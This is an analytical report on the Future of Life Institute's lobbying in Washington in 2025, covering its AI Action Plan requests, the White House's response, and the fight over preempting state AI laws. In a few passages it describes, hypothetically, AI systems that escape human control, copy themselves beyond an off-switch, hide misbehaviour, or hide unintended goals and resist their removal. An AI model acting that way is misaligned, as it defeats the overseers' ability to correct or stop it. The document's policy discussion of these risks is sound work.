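# The Future of Life Institute's Washington strategy in 2025

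## What is the Future of Life Institute, and whom did it send to Washington?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it in 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Elon Musk funded its first research grants and was still an external adviser in March 2025, according to *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) by Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief government affairs officer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave more, in cryptocurrency, in 2021. His gift made up most of FLI's income that year, which rose to $549.5 million from $482,479 in 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. FLI spent about $16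 million in 2021 and ended the year with assets of $537 million, far more than most advocacy groups hold.

FLI became widely known in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model. FLI published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Musk and tens of thousands of others signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. FLI's central worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks, and it wants governments to set binding limits before anyone builds it. FLI promotes an international agreement on AI abroad, and in Washington it has asked for a moratorium on developing systems that could escape human control.

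### Washington in January 2025

That programme had few natural allies in Washington when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Republicans controlled the House and the Senate. On his first day, Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and directed officials to undo any agency actions under Biden's order that conflicted with that aim. It also gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

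The order did contain language a lobbyist could use. It listed "human flourishing" and national security among the purposes of American dominance, and it called for AI free of ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". Van Beek used both phrases in the proposals he sent to the White House that March, and he cited the order by number when he asked for action against AI with superhuman powers of persuasion.

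One of the officials in charge of the plan was David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his special adviser for AI and crypto. Sacks had little patience with warnings about the technology. Later in 2025 he accused the AI company Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Regulatory capture means bending public rules to private advantage, so the accusation would not fit FLI well, since it is a non-profit with no product to sell. But FLI's case also rested on the dangers of AI, and Sacks was one of the people it had to persuade.

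While Washington loosened its rules, the states were writing their own. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Most were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated sexual images of children. A company that dislikes such laws can fight them state by state or ask Congress to preempt them, which means displacing state law with federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself.

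Colorado's AI Act was the broadest of the 2024 laws. It covers AI systems that help make "consequential" decisions about people in housing, employment, health care or education. For example, a firm that sells tenant-screening software must document how the system works and take reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination, even if no applicant has complained. As of September 2025, the act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. If Congress preempted it, Colorado could no longer enforce those duties, and the firm would be subject to a federal rule or to no rule at all.

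The difference between those two outcomes was central to the fights of 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that when Congress has overridden state laws, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule. It did so for vehicle emissions in 1967, when it allowed only California to seek a waiver. They also cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but must itself regulate private actors there. The proposal that reached the Senate in the summer of 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws without providing a federal replacement. FLI wanted more rules for AI, and the states were the only place where legislators were still passing them. It opposed the moratorium, which the Senate struck out in July.

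### The people

Van Beek was FLI's best-connected employee in Washington. He worked on John Thune's 2004 Senate campaign in South Dakota and followed him to the Senate in 2005, according to *Jason Van Beek*, a speaker biography from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When Thune chaired the Commerce Committee, Van Beek was its general counsel and policy director for consumer protection, oversight and investigations. He then became Thune's oversight counsel while Thune was majority whip, the party's second-ranking post in the Senate. In that job he dealt with technology companies and privacy. Van Beek says he was the Commerce Committee's top investigator and conducted inquiries into large technology firms. He also served as Thune's staff designee to the Armed Services Committee and advised him on intelligence and nuclear weapons.

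FLI has not said when it hired Van Beek, but he was in post by 14 March 2025, the date on his proposals for the AI Action Plan. He says he worked for Thune for 20 years, which, counted from 2005, would mean he left the Senate around the start of 2025. Thune became Senate majority leader that January. The Future of Life Institute's staff biography, *Jason Van Beek*, describes him as the former "General Counsel for Senate Majority Leader John Thune", but this uses Thune's present title and does not establish that Van Beek worked for him after he became leader.

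The choice was a departure for FLI. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* names three people who lobbied for it on spending and competition bills in earlier Congresses, all of whom had worked for Democrats (Martin Heinrich, Robert Andrews and Rosa DeLauro). On a later engagement, listed separately by ProPublica, the only lobbyist with a background in Senate offices, Callie Fuselier, had been a staff assistant to two Democratic senators. FLI's own policy staff had not come from Republican politics in Washington either. FLI's profile *Landon Klein* describes an earlier director of US policy who came from the committee staff of the California State Assembly.

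Michael Kleinman, the head of US policy, fits that older pattern better than the new one. He came to FLI from Meta's AI policy team, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman*. Before that he was senior director for technology and human rights at Amnesty International USA, working on subjects including online harassment, surveillance, and technology and reproductive rights, according to Amnesty International USA's *Michael Kleinman*. Earlier, he was an aid worker in Afghanistan, Sudan and Iraq and founded a company that collected survey data in conflict zones. Neither biography mentions a job in Republican politics.

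Kleinman's hiring date is not public. He held the post by 3 October 2025, when FLI released his statement on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety practices. FLI does not list his duties, but the statement gives a fair idea of his public role. In that statement, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, Kleinman (2025) praised a Democratic governor for signing the bill, cited polling of Republican voters, and argued that both Republican and Democratic states would have to keep legislating until strong federal standards existed. He was still speaking for FLI on state and federal law after the midterm elections of November 2026.

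Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Mark Brakel, its director of policy, is a former Dutch government adviser and diplomat who leads the team that advises governments, according to SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025). FLI also lists a chief state affairs officer, a litigation strategist and a lead for AI and national security on its policy team.

### What a leader's former aide can do

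The Senate majority leader largely decides which bills come to the floor and when. A lobby group that wants to stop a provision, or attach one to a bill that is certain to pass, needs to know what the leader's staff will accept and who among them is handling the text. Someone who worked beside those people for years knows whom to call and is more likely to get an answer. The committee experience also matters, since the Commerce Committee handles much of the Senate's technology legislation. A Republican office that might dismiss the people behind the pause letter has to treat a long-serving Thune adviser as one of its own. FLI was open about the connection, and the author note in its March 2025 submission gives Thune's name and new title in the second sentence.

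FLI's opponents had been hiring in the same way for years. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* found that one of the three lobbyists on a 2024 filing by a firm working for Microsoft had spent eight years with Mitch McConnell, Thune's predecessor as Republican leader. Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety work, a cause close to FLI's, hired Senator Kyrsten Sinema's former chief of staff in March 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Michael Brownlie*. Unlike Thune, who had just become Senate majority leader, Sinema had just left office.

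No known record shows that Van Beek lobbied his old employer. The site congress.wiki, which compiles disclosure data, lists Fuselier, Chris Fetzer, Elaine Hillgrove and Matthew Cutts as FLI's lobbyists, and all four work for Dentons, a law firm that FLI hired. But the lack of a record proves little, because the official form could hardly have recorded such a contact. Filers mark the chambers and agencies they approached and name their lobbyists, but they do not have to name a senator or an aide, as a *Lobbying Report* (2026) from a different campaign on superintelligence illustrates. Hillier had the same problem with Microsoft's filings.

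An employee counts as a lobbyist under the disclosure law only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of the time he works for a client over three months, so a head of government affairs can hold some meetings without appearing in any filing. Federal law also bars senior Senate staff from lobbying senators or their aides for a year after they leave. Whether that ban covered Van Beek in 2025 depends on his Senate salary and his last day there. If it did, he was useful to FLI that year for advice and drafting, and other people had to lobby the Senate.

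### The money

FLI spent little on formal lobbying. Its filings through Dentons total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to congress.wiki, a secondary tracker. The site lists five quarterly reports, the first four of which would cover 2025. If those five reports account for the whole total in equal amounts, FLI paid Dentons about $90,000 a quarter, or $360,000 for 2025. The official filings may differ from this estimate.

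Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in the same year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. FLI's share would be a little under 0.3 per cent. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen advised Trump, paid outside lobbyists $1 million, more than triple its 2024 figure. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants AI companies to respect its members' copyrights, paid more than $1 million. FLI's share of the lobbyists was similarly small. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of all those registered, reported work on AI in 2025.

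The $130 million is a rough estimate. Bloomberg Government counted the whole value of any filing that mentioned AI, even if the same fee also covered work on taxes or trade, which inflates the total. But it left out spending on in-house lobbyists, and the largest technology firms spend a great deal on them. The estimate for FLI is also incomplete, since payments to Dentons do not include the salaries of Van Beek and Kleinman, or advertising of the kind FLI bought in 2026. Neither omission is likely to change the order of magnitude. FLI could not hold as many meetings in Washington as the industry did, which made it even more important to have someone who knew how the majority leader's office worked.

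## What did it ask for in the AI Action Plan, and what did it get?

FLI's first formal chance to influence the new administration was a public request for information (RFI) on the AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ran it through NITRD, an office that coordinates federal computing research, and anyone could respond from 6 February to 15 March 2025. The terms leaned towards industry. OSTP asked how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. It later published 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*.

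Van Beek submitted FLI's response on 14 March. It has six parts and contains 13 requests, several of which would have put legal duties on AI companies.

### What FLI asked for

The longest part is about control of the technology. Van Beek asked for a moratorium on developing AI systems that could escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. He called it "targeted", and it would not have affected most AI work. It would have given time to develop safeguards, but he did not say how officials would recognise the systems it covered or what would end it. He also wanted the government to closely monitor work towards superintelligence, perhaps through a new office in the National Security Council.

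Every advanced system would also need an off-switch, which Van Beek defines as one that automatically halts the system when it behaves dangerously or breaks its rules, after which only a person can restart it. The most capable and autonomous systems would have a dead-man's switch, which stops a machine when an expected signal fails to arrive, much as a train brakes when the driver lets go of the handle. This offers more protection against an AI that hides its misbehaviour, because nobody has to detect the misbehaviour first. Developers would have to test the switches regularly. Van Beek did not say who would define dangerous behaviour, or how a switch would stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

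Along with these controls, he proposed antitrust enforcement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). His main evidence was a January 2025 FTC staff report on the multi-billion-dollar partnerships between cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He wanted companies to notify the government before they bought or invested in AI firms, and officials to check joint projects for collusion.

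In the second part, FLI asks for a ban on AI capable of superhuman persuasion. The FTC would begin by investigating suspect models, using its power to compel companies to hand over evidence. Congress would then let the agency impose penalties, and a ban would follow. Van Beek quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. FLI also proposes a council of religious representatives, led jointly by OSTP and the White House Faith Office, to advise on ethical guidelines for AI. FLI later did much more with religious groups.

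On jobs, the institute asked only that the Secretary of Labor track how AI affects employment, publish the results state by state, and plan how to soften the losses.

In the fourth part, on exports, Van Beek proposed a category of "RESTRICT" models, the few that could help an adversary carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would decide which models belonged in it, drawing on assessments by the intelligence agencies. Export controls would apply to these models even if they were open-source. Some companies, such as Meta, publish their models for anyone to download, so a control that exempted published models would not stop a foreign army from using one. Van Beek doubted that Meta's terms of service would stop it either.

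Under today's rules, if a buyer in an approved country resells advanced chips to a foreign weapons laboratory, the chips go on working unless someone finds and seizes them. FLI proposed that the chips running these models need a licence that an authorised server must regularly renew. Each chip would shut itself down if the renewal signals stopped or if it detected that it was outside its approved area, and a tamper-resistant module would keep the owner from removing the check. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, would run the system for clusters above a set computing threshold.

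As Van Beek wrote it, the licence would cover large clusters in Texas or Virginia as well as exported chips, so the government could switch off an American company's hardware by declining to renew the licence. This would be a second off-switch, built into the hardware, although it is presented as export policy.

The two remaining parts deal with security inside the companies. AI companies that wanted privileged access to the electricity grid would first have to show that they could protect their technology from foreign theft. Employees would be able to report signs of lost control, negligence or ideological bias through a confidential whistleblower programme that protected them from retaliation. Companies would also have to report critical security incidents within 72 hours, on a standard form detailing the affected systems and the likely consequences.

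### How FLI made its case

Much of this would have been familiar to readers of FLI's 2023 pause letter, but the reasons were new. FLI usually warns that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. The submission's first heading is instead about protecting the presidency from "power loss", whether to an AI that nobody controls or to a rival authority. The words "extinction" and "safety" do not appear in the submission. "Existential" appears twice, once for "existential challenges to the presidency" and once for the questions that religions address.

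The submission's second sentence names Musk, who was then leading the administration's Department of Government Efficiency, as a funder and adviser. Van Beek cites him again in support of the moratorium, as one of the prominent figures who had urged caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. FLI's own letter had called for a pause on such systems, but the submission describes the letter only as the start of a global debate.

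The persuasion ban appears under a heading about AI "free from ideological agendas", a phrase close to the wording of Trump's January order. The ban fits that heading only loosely, since a chatbot can talk someone into a fraudulent investment without any ideology. The research Van Beek cites here, by an adviser to Musk's company xAI, concerns biases in the values of AI systems, not their power to persuade.

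Other groups with similar fears wrote to OSTP more directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence since before FLI existed, argued that AI poses existential risks. MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* also recommends coordinating with China, while FLI left its support for an international agreement out of its submission. MIRI approached sceptical officials differently from FLI, stating its fear openly and then arguing that its recommendations would strengthen American policy whatever they thought of extinction risk.

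ControlAI, another non-profit, was blunter. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), dated the same day as FLI's, warns that if companies build AI that matches humans at every economically valuable task, "we will all be dead". It asks for a licensing regulator and a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. But it also tailors its pitch to Trump, offering him an international agreement on AI as "the biggest deal in human history".

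The drawback of FLI's choice was that Van Beek did not explain why control might fail. He wrote that self-improving systems could "evolve beyond their original programming", which tells an official little about why the president should worry. METR, a group that tests the abilities of AI models, gave an explanation in one sentence of its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025): AI systems could plausibly acquire unintended goals, hide them and resist attempts to remove them.

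FLI's approach is defensible because it softened its reasons far more than its demands, and a moratorium is a major request. It also did not hide its wider views. The newsletter that announced the proposals, *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, also promoted an essay by FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, on why humanity "must close the gates" to human-level AI. Anthropic, a company known for its attention to AI risk, adapted its language too. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compared Anthropic's submission to a pill that a dog owner hides in peanut butter. But officials can act on the reasons a group borrows to persuade them and still ignore its request.

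Van Beek wrote nothing about preemption. Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, all asked for federal law to override state AI laws, according to Just Security's survey of the submissions. Van Beek may have left the subject out because the RFI was about federal policy, but the omission meant that FLI did not contest the industry's request in the same forum.

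FLI had noticed the problem by 22 April. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk to AI researchers, Brakel (2025) described the companies' complaints about a "fragmented regulatory environment" as code for stopping the states from acting. His plainer version of FLI's requests kept the moratorium, the shutdown mechanism and incident reporting, but omitted the presidency and the Faith Office. He added mandatory testing of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Van Beek had not requested.

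### What the White House published

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. Sacks, science adviser Michael Kratsios and acting national security adviser Marco Rubio signed it. In the introduction, they describe a race for "global dominance" that they say the United States must win, and they also promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

Of FLI's 13 requests, the White House adopted one, partly adopted three, ignored seven, and moved in the opposite direction on two. The comparison below uses the copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI policy.

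| FLI's request | The Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on AI that could escape control | No limits on development; research on AI control | Ignored |
| Government insight into superintelligence | Tests of leading models with their developers; intelligence on foreign projects | Partly adopted |
| Mandatory off-switches | Nothing comparable | Ignored |
| Stronger antitrust enforcement | Review of FTC cases that may burden AI innovation | Reversed |
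| Ban on superhuman persuasion | Nothing on persuasion; a bias rule for AI that agencies buy | Ignored |
| Religious council with the Faith Office | Nothing | Ignored |
| Labor Department tracking of job losses | AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department | Adopted |
| Export controls on the most dangerous models, including open ones | Support for open models | Reversed |
| Expiring licences for chips | Nothing | Ignored |
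| Geolocation in chips | A proposal to "explore" location verification | Partly adopted |
| Grid access conditional on security | More power and faster permits, without that condition | Ignored |
| Whistleblower programme | Nothing | Ignored |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Response planning and voluntary sharing | Partly adopted |

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, wrote that the Plan increased oversight of AI while keeping "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations" (quoted in Iyer, 2025, *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*). The White House was willing to study the technology and prepare for failures, but much less willing to put new duties on AI companies.

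Workforce monitoring fits that pattern and is FLI's clearest match. The new hub would regularly analyze AI's effect on jobs and plan for a range of scenarios, and the Labor Department would use available funds to retrain displaced workers. The Plan omits only the state-by-state breakdown FLI wanted. But the White House did not share FLI's expectations. Van Beek had warned that human-level AI would replace entire job categories, while the White House promises in the Plan's introduction that AI will complement Americans' work without replacing it.

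The plan matches the request less closely on chip location. Under the plan, the Commerce Department and other agencies would work with industry to "explore" features that confirm a chip is not in a country of concern. Van Beek wanted such features to be compulsory and a chip in the wrong place to stop working.

The AI Action Plan gave federal testing a firmer place than many had expected. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, would evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, "in partnership with" their developers. A company could still decline, so this falls short of the mandatory tests Brakel wanted.

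On the FTC, the White House did the opposite of what FLI wanted. It told the agency to review every investigation begun under Biden to make sure that none rested on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", and to seek changes to past orders and settlements on the same ground. The instruction does not single out antitrust cases or apply to the Justice Department. Still, Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) named Microsoft as a likely winner, and Microsoft is one of the three cloud companies whose partnerships Van Beek wanted the agency to examine. The instruction also made the FTC unlikely to act against superhuman persuasion.

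The other reversal was on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The White House praised their "geostrategic value" and let developers decide whether to release them. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American technology. FLI's argument therefore had some sympathy inside the administration, but the White House did not adopt it.

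The argument against restrictions was that developers around the world will build on Chinese open models if American ones are not available. Van Beek wanted to restrict only a small category of dangerous models, so the government could have addressed both concerns by restricting those and promoting the rest, but the White House did not make that distinction.

The persuasion ban is the clearest example of the risk in FLI's framing. Van Beek had presented it as a way to keep ideology out of AI. The White House acted against ideology by proposing that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", but a model could satisfy that rule and still be superhumanly persuasive.

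The plan also addressed state AI laws, about which Van Beek had written nothing. Federal agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they awarded AI-related money, and could limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would also examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. The White House added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation, but it did not say which laws would qualify. A state considering a strict AI law could not know whether it would lose money. These measures were milder than the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier, but they served a similar purpose.

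### Did FLI's submission make a difference?

It is impossible to tell from the Plan's text whether FLI influenced it. Van Beek's submission, like ControlAI's, carried a notice that let the government reuse its contents without attribution, so the White House could have borrowed a proposal without crediting it. But others also backed every request on which FLI made progress.

Anthropic had asked the White House to monitor AI's effects on the economy, including the composition of the workforce, and Brakel had praised its labour market proposals. Anthropic and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, had pressed for action against chip smuggling. The Republican senator Tom Cotton soon used the Plan's reference to location verification to promote his chip security bill, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration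 recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties applauded the idea of location verification. Three think tanks had asked for a national database of AI incidents, and Google was among those that wanted the government to work with AI companies on assessing security threats.

Several of these groups could claim at least as much credit as FLI. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, MacKenzie listed seven areas where the Plan matched ARI's proposals, including export controls, incident response and model evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) also welcomed the fact that the administration's AI orders included issues the institute had raised.

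The White House did not adopt the Faith Office council, the expiring chip licences or the security condition on grid access. These were among FLI's most unusual proposals, so their adoption would have been better evidence of its influence than overlap on popular ones. FLI may have strengthened the case for popular proposals, but nothing in the Plan shows that its submission in particular made a difference.

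The idea of an off-switch resurfaced in 2026, when Trump voiced some support for a "kill switch". By the Future of Life Institute's own account, he did so after it became clear that AI's hacking abilities threatened the financial system. The new models are therefore a likelier cause of his support than the institute's proposal from the year before.

### FLI's reaction

FLI was cautiously positive in public. Kleinman told Transformer that parts of the Plan were a "step in the right direction", but he called it a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control explicitly and "at best a start" overall. Other advocates of AI safeguards were warmer. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it, and Carson found it "cautiously promising".

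Low expectations explain some of that warmth. Many in the field had feared the plan would ignore AI's risks, but the White House backed research into how AI systems work and how to control them. It even proposed one firm rule, that institutions with federal research funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Van Beek had also warned of AI-designed biological weapons, but as a reason to restrict models.

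Kleinman's criticism concerned the core of FLI's programme. Van Beek had put loss of control first and tied it to the president's own power, but the White House still treated control mainly as a research problem that made AI harder to use in defence. A year later, FLI was still complaining about the lack of binding rules. When Trump set up an AI working group by executive order in 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) welcomed "an important step in the right direction" but objected that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

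## How did it fight the federal ban on state AI laws?

While the White House was still writing the AI Action Plan, House Republicans tried to block state AI laws through legislation. On 14 May 2025, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a budget text that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems for ten years. The House passed this moratorium on 22 May as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium was unrelated to the one Van Beek had requested in March, which would have restricted companies rather than states.

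Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held only 53 seats. They could avoid that threshold through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. But reconciliation restricts provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a plain ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends money.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. Under his 5 June version, states that enforced their AI laws risked losing broadband funding. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, objected to using broadband as "a bargaining chip". A later version applied the condition to a $500 million infrastructure programme (Perrigo and Chow, 2025, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*). In principle, Colorado could then have kept enforcing its AI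 Act by refusing the money.

Cruz still needed votes, because four Republican defectors could remove the provision if every Democrat opposed it. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee were already resisting it. Blackburn had campaigned for children's online safety and for Nashville's musicians. In the last days of June, she and Cruz negotiated a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness.

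A state law could lose its exemption if it placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI. If a state required chatbot companies to check their users' ages, for example, a company could argue in court that the checks burdened its system too heavily. The state would then have to defend a child-safety law that the compromise was supposed to spare. In *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), Public Citizen wrote, "This new language fixes nothing." A coalition of 140 groups warned that the wording gave technology companies "a clear path to challenge nearly any state law in court".

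Blackburn gave up on the compromise almost at once and proposed an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1, after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

### The case for the moratorium, and FLI's answer

Supporters of the ban mainly argued that state laws were becoming a patchwork. In a letter to Senate leaders on 9 June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in states and localities that year. The number exaggerates the problem, since most bills fail and most of the AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow. The associations also made a better argument, that a strict law in just one large state restricts the products sold in states that chose not to regulate, because companies want to sell the same product everywhere and so build it to satisfy the strictest rules.

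The other argument for the ban was about competition with China. Trump later wrote in an executive order, quoted by the law firm Goodwin (2025), that to win the race, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Some Republicans agreed that America was in a race but rejected this conclusion. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, wrote on behalf of most Republican governors that America would not beat China by sacrificing its people's health and safety.

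FLI's best-known reply came from Van Beek, who told the Washington Post that under preemption a nail salon in the capital "would have more rules to follow" than the AI companies. This is an exaggeration. The business associations described the moratorium as covering "AI-specific" rules, which would leave AI companies subject to ordinary law on fraud or discrimination. The comparison is more accurate for industry-specific rules, because salons have to follow hygiene and licensing rules written for them and there would have been very few rules written for AI.

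General laws are also hard to use against a system nobody can inspect, as more than 100 organisations argued in NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a 19 May letter to Congress. A tenant rejected by screening software may have a good discrimination claim, but she can't prove it without knowing how the software scored her. A state law that forces the vendor to document the system may be her only way to find out.

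Kleinman answered the competition argument more directly that November, in a TIME article called *Banning AI Regulation Will Endanger American Kids*. He wrote that airlines, drug companies and sandwich shops all have to meet safety standards, and American innovation is still "the envy of the world". He called an exception for AI "corporate welfare". This is a fair reply to the claim that rules kill innovation, but it doesn't address the objection to a patchwork of state laws. Airlines and drug companies mostly follow national safety standards, so his examples suggest that a single federal rule can work well.

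FLI could accept that. It objected to the moratorium because states would lose their powers first, with no guarantee that Congress would replace the lost rules. Critics had good reason to expect that it wouldn't. Perrigo and Chow note that Congress had passed no significant new technology rules in decades.

### What FLI did

FLI's newsletter *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025) lists the institute's contributions. FLI released a video advertisement on the dangers of preemption. Van Beek spoke to the Washington Post and, in an interview with the Washington Reporter, described the industry's approach as "let the companies run wild". Tegmark gave a statement to TIME and other outlets. The newsletter also mentions a talk in Singapore in which Brakel analysed how technology companies lobby for preemption.

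Tegmark's statement welcomed the result of the vote, so it came too late to affect it. Brakel's talk was probably the one he gave to AI researchers in April, before the House committee had approved the provision. That leaves the advertisement and Van Beek's interviews as FLI's known public work against the moratorium while it was before Congress. FLI's lobbyists at Dentons may have done more in private.

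In his statement, Tegmark called the moratorium a "Big Tech power grab" that threatened families and jobs, language that almost any opponent could have used. But he also said that AI companies' chief executives had admitted they could not control their own systems and were demanding immunity anyway. Van Beek had barely explained the danger of losing control in his March submission, whereas Tegmark made it part of an argument about states' rights to legislate.

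FLI did not sign the letter of 19 May, although ARI, Encode AI, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen did. It also did not sign the main coalition letter against the second attempt, in November. One possible reason is that the signatories included Greenpeace, the Southern Poverty Law Center and several large unions, while FLI was trying to win over Republicans. But a missing signature is weak evidence of inactivity, since ARI, which had been one of the busiest opponents of the moratorium, did not sign the November letter either.

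Other groups did most of the visible organising:

- Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) describes a petition that it coordinated with Consumer Reports, ARI, Accountable Tech, Public Citizen and others.
- Encode AI (2025), Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led more than 140 groups in a letter to the Senate at the end of June.
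- State legislators from all 50 states, 260 in total, wrote to Congress with a South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat as lead signatories. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names five of the organisations behind that letter, and FLI is not among them.

### Who defeated the moratorium?

The opponents with the most influence over Republican senators were other Republicans. Sanders claimed to speak for a majority of the party's governors. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter calling the ban "sweeping and wholly destructive" of reasonable state efforts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose 10-Year AI Regulation Ban* (2025). These officials would have lost their own powers, so they had a reason to oppose the ban that had little to do with superintelligence. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative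 think tank close to many Republican offices, also warned against overriding the states without federal safeguards.

Blackburn's change of mind was decisive, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, may have influenced it. He said on his podcast that he had called her about striking the provision. Perrigo and Chow also name Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, and Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, among those on the right who fought it. They quote Tegmark only for his reaction. Transformer's account of the Republican revolt does not mention FLI.

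Van Beek may have helped in ways that left no record, such as by privately warning former colleagues that they were losing votes, but FLI has not claimed this. Its newsletter credits "a strong bipartisan coalition" with the victory and gives much more space to the governors, attorneys general and legislators than to FLI's own work. On the available evidence, FLI was a minor participant, and the moratorium would probably have failed even without FLI.

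The 99–1 vote to strike the moratorium makes the victory look bigger than it was. By the time senators voted, before dawn, Blackburn had left the compromise and Republican leaders knew they lacked the votes to keep the provision, so its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. Even Cruz, who had led the effort, voted to strike it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, possibly by mistake. The real division was probably much closer to even, with a handful of Republicans deciding the outcome.

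Senators could vote against this moratorium and still support preemption. Blackburn told Wired that Congress could not block state laws "until" it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. A year later she was calling for "one national standard" for AI, according to WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. FLI kept citing the 99–1 vote as proof that the Senate had rejected preemption, but the vote was a poor guide to what Republican senators would do when offered a different bill.

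### The second attempt

Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws within five months. In November, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and party leaders in Congress looked for a way to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The annual defence bill nearly always passes, so a senator who disliked an AI clause in it would have had to hold up military policy to block the clause. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported the effort on 19 November.

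More than 250 organisations protested the same day in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). FLI worked separately. Along with Kleinman's article, it published an online form that Americans could use to write to their representatives. It promoted the form in its newsletter *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, which went to more than 65,000 subscribers, up from 44,000 in the summer. FLI claimed that the public opposed preemption by three to one. It listed loss of control last among the concerns that states would be unable to address, after jobs, children, surveillance and discrimination. FLI has not said how many people used the form.

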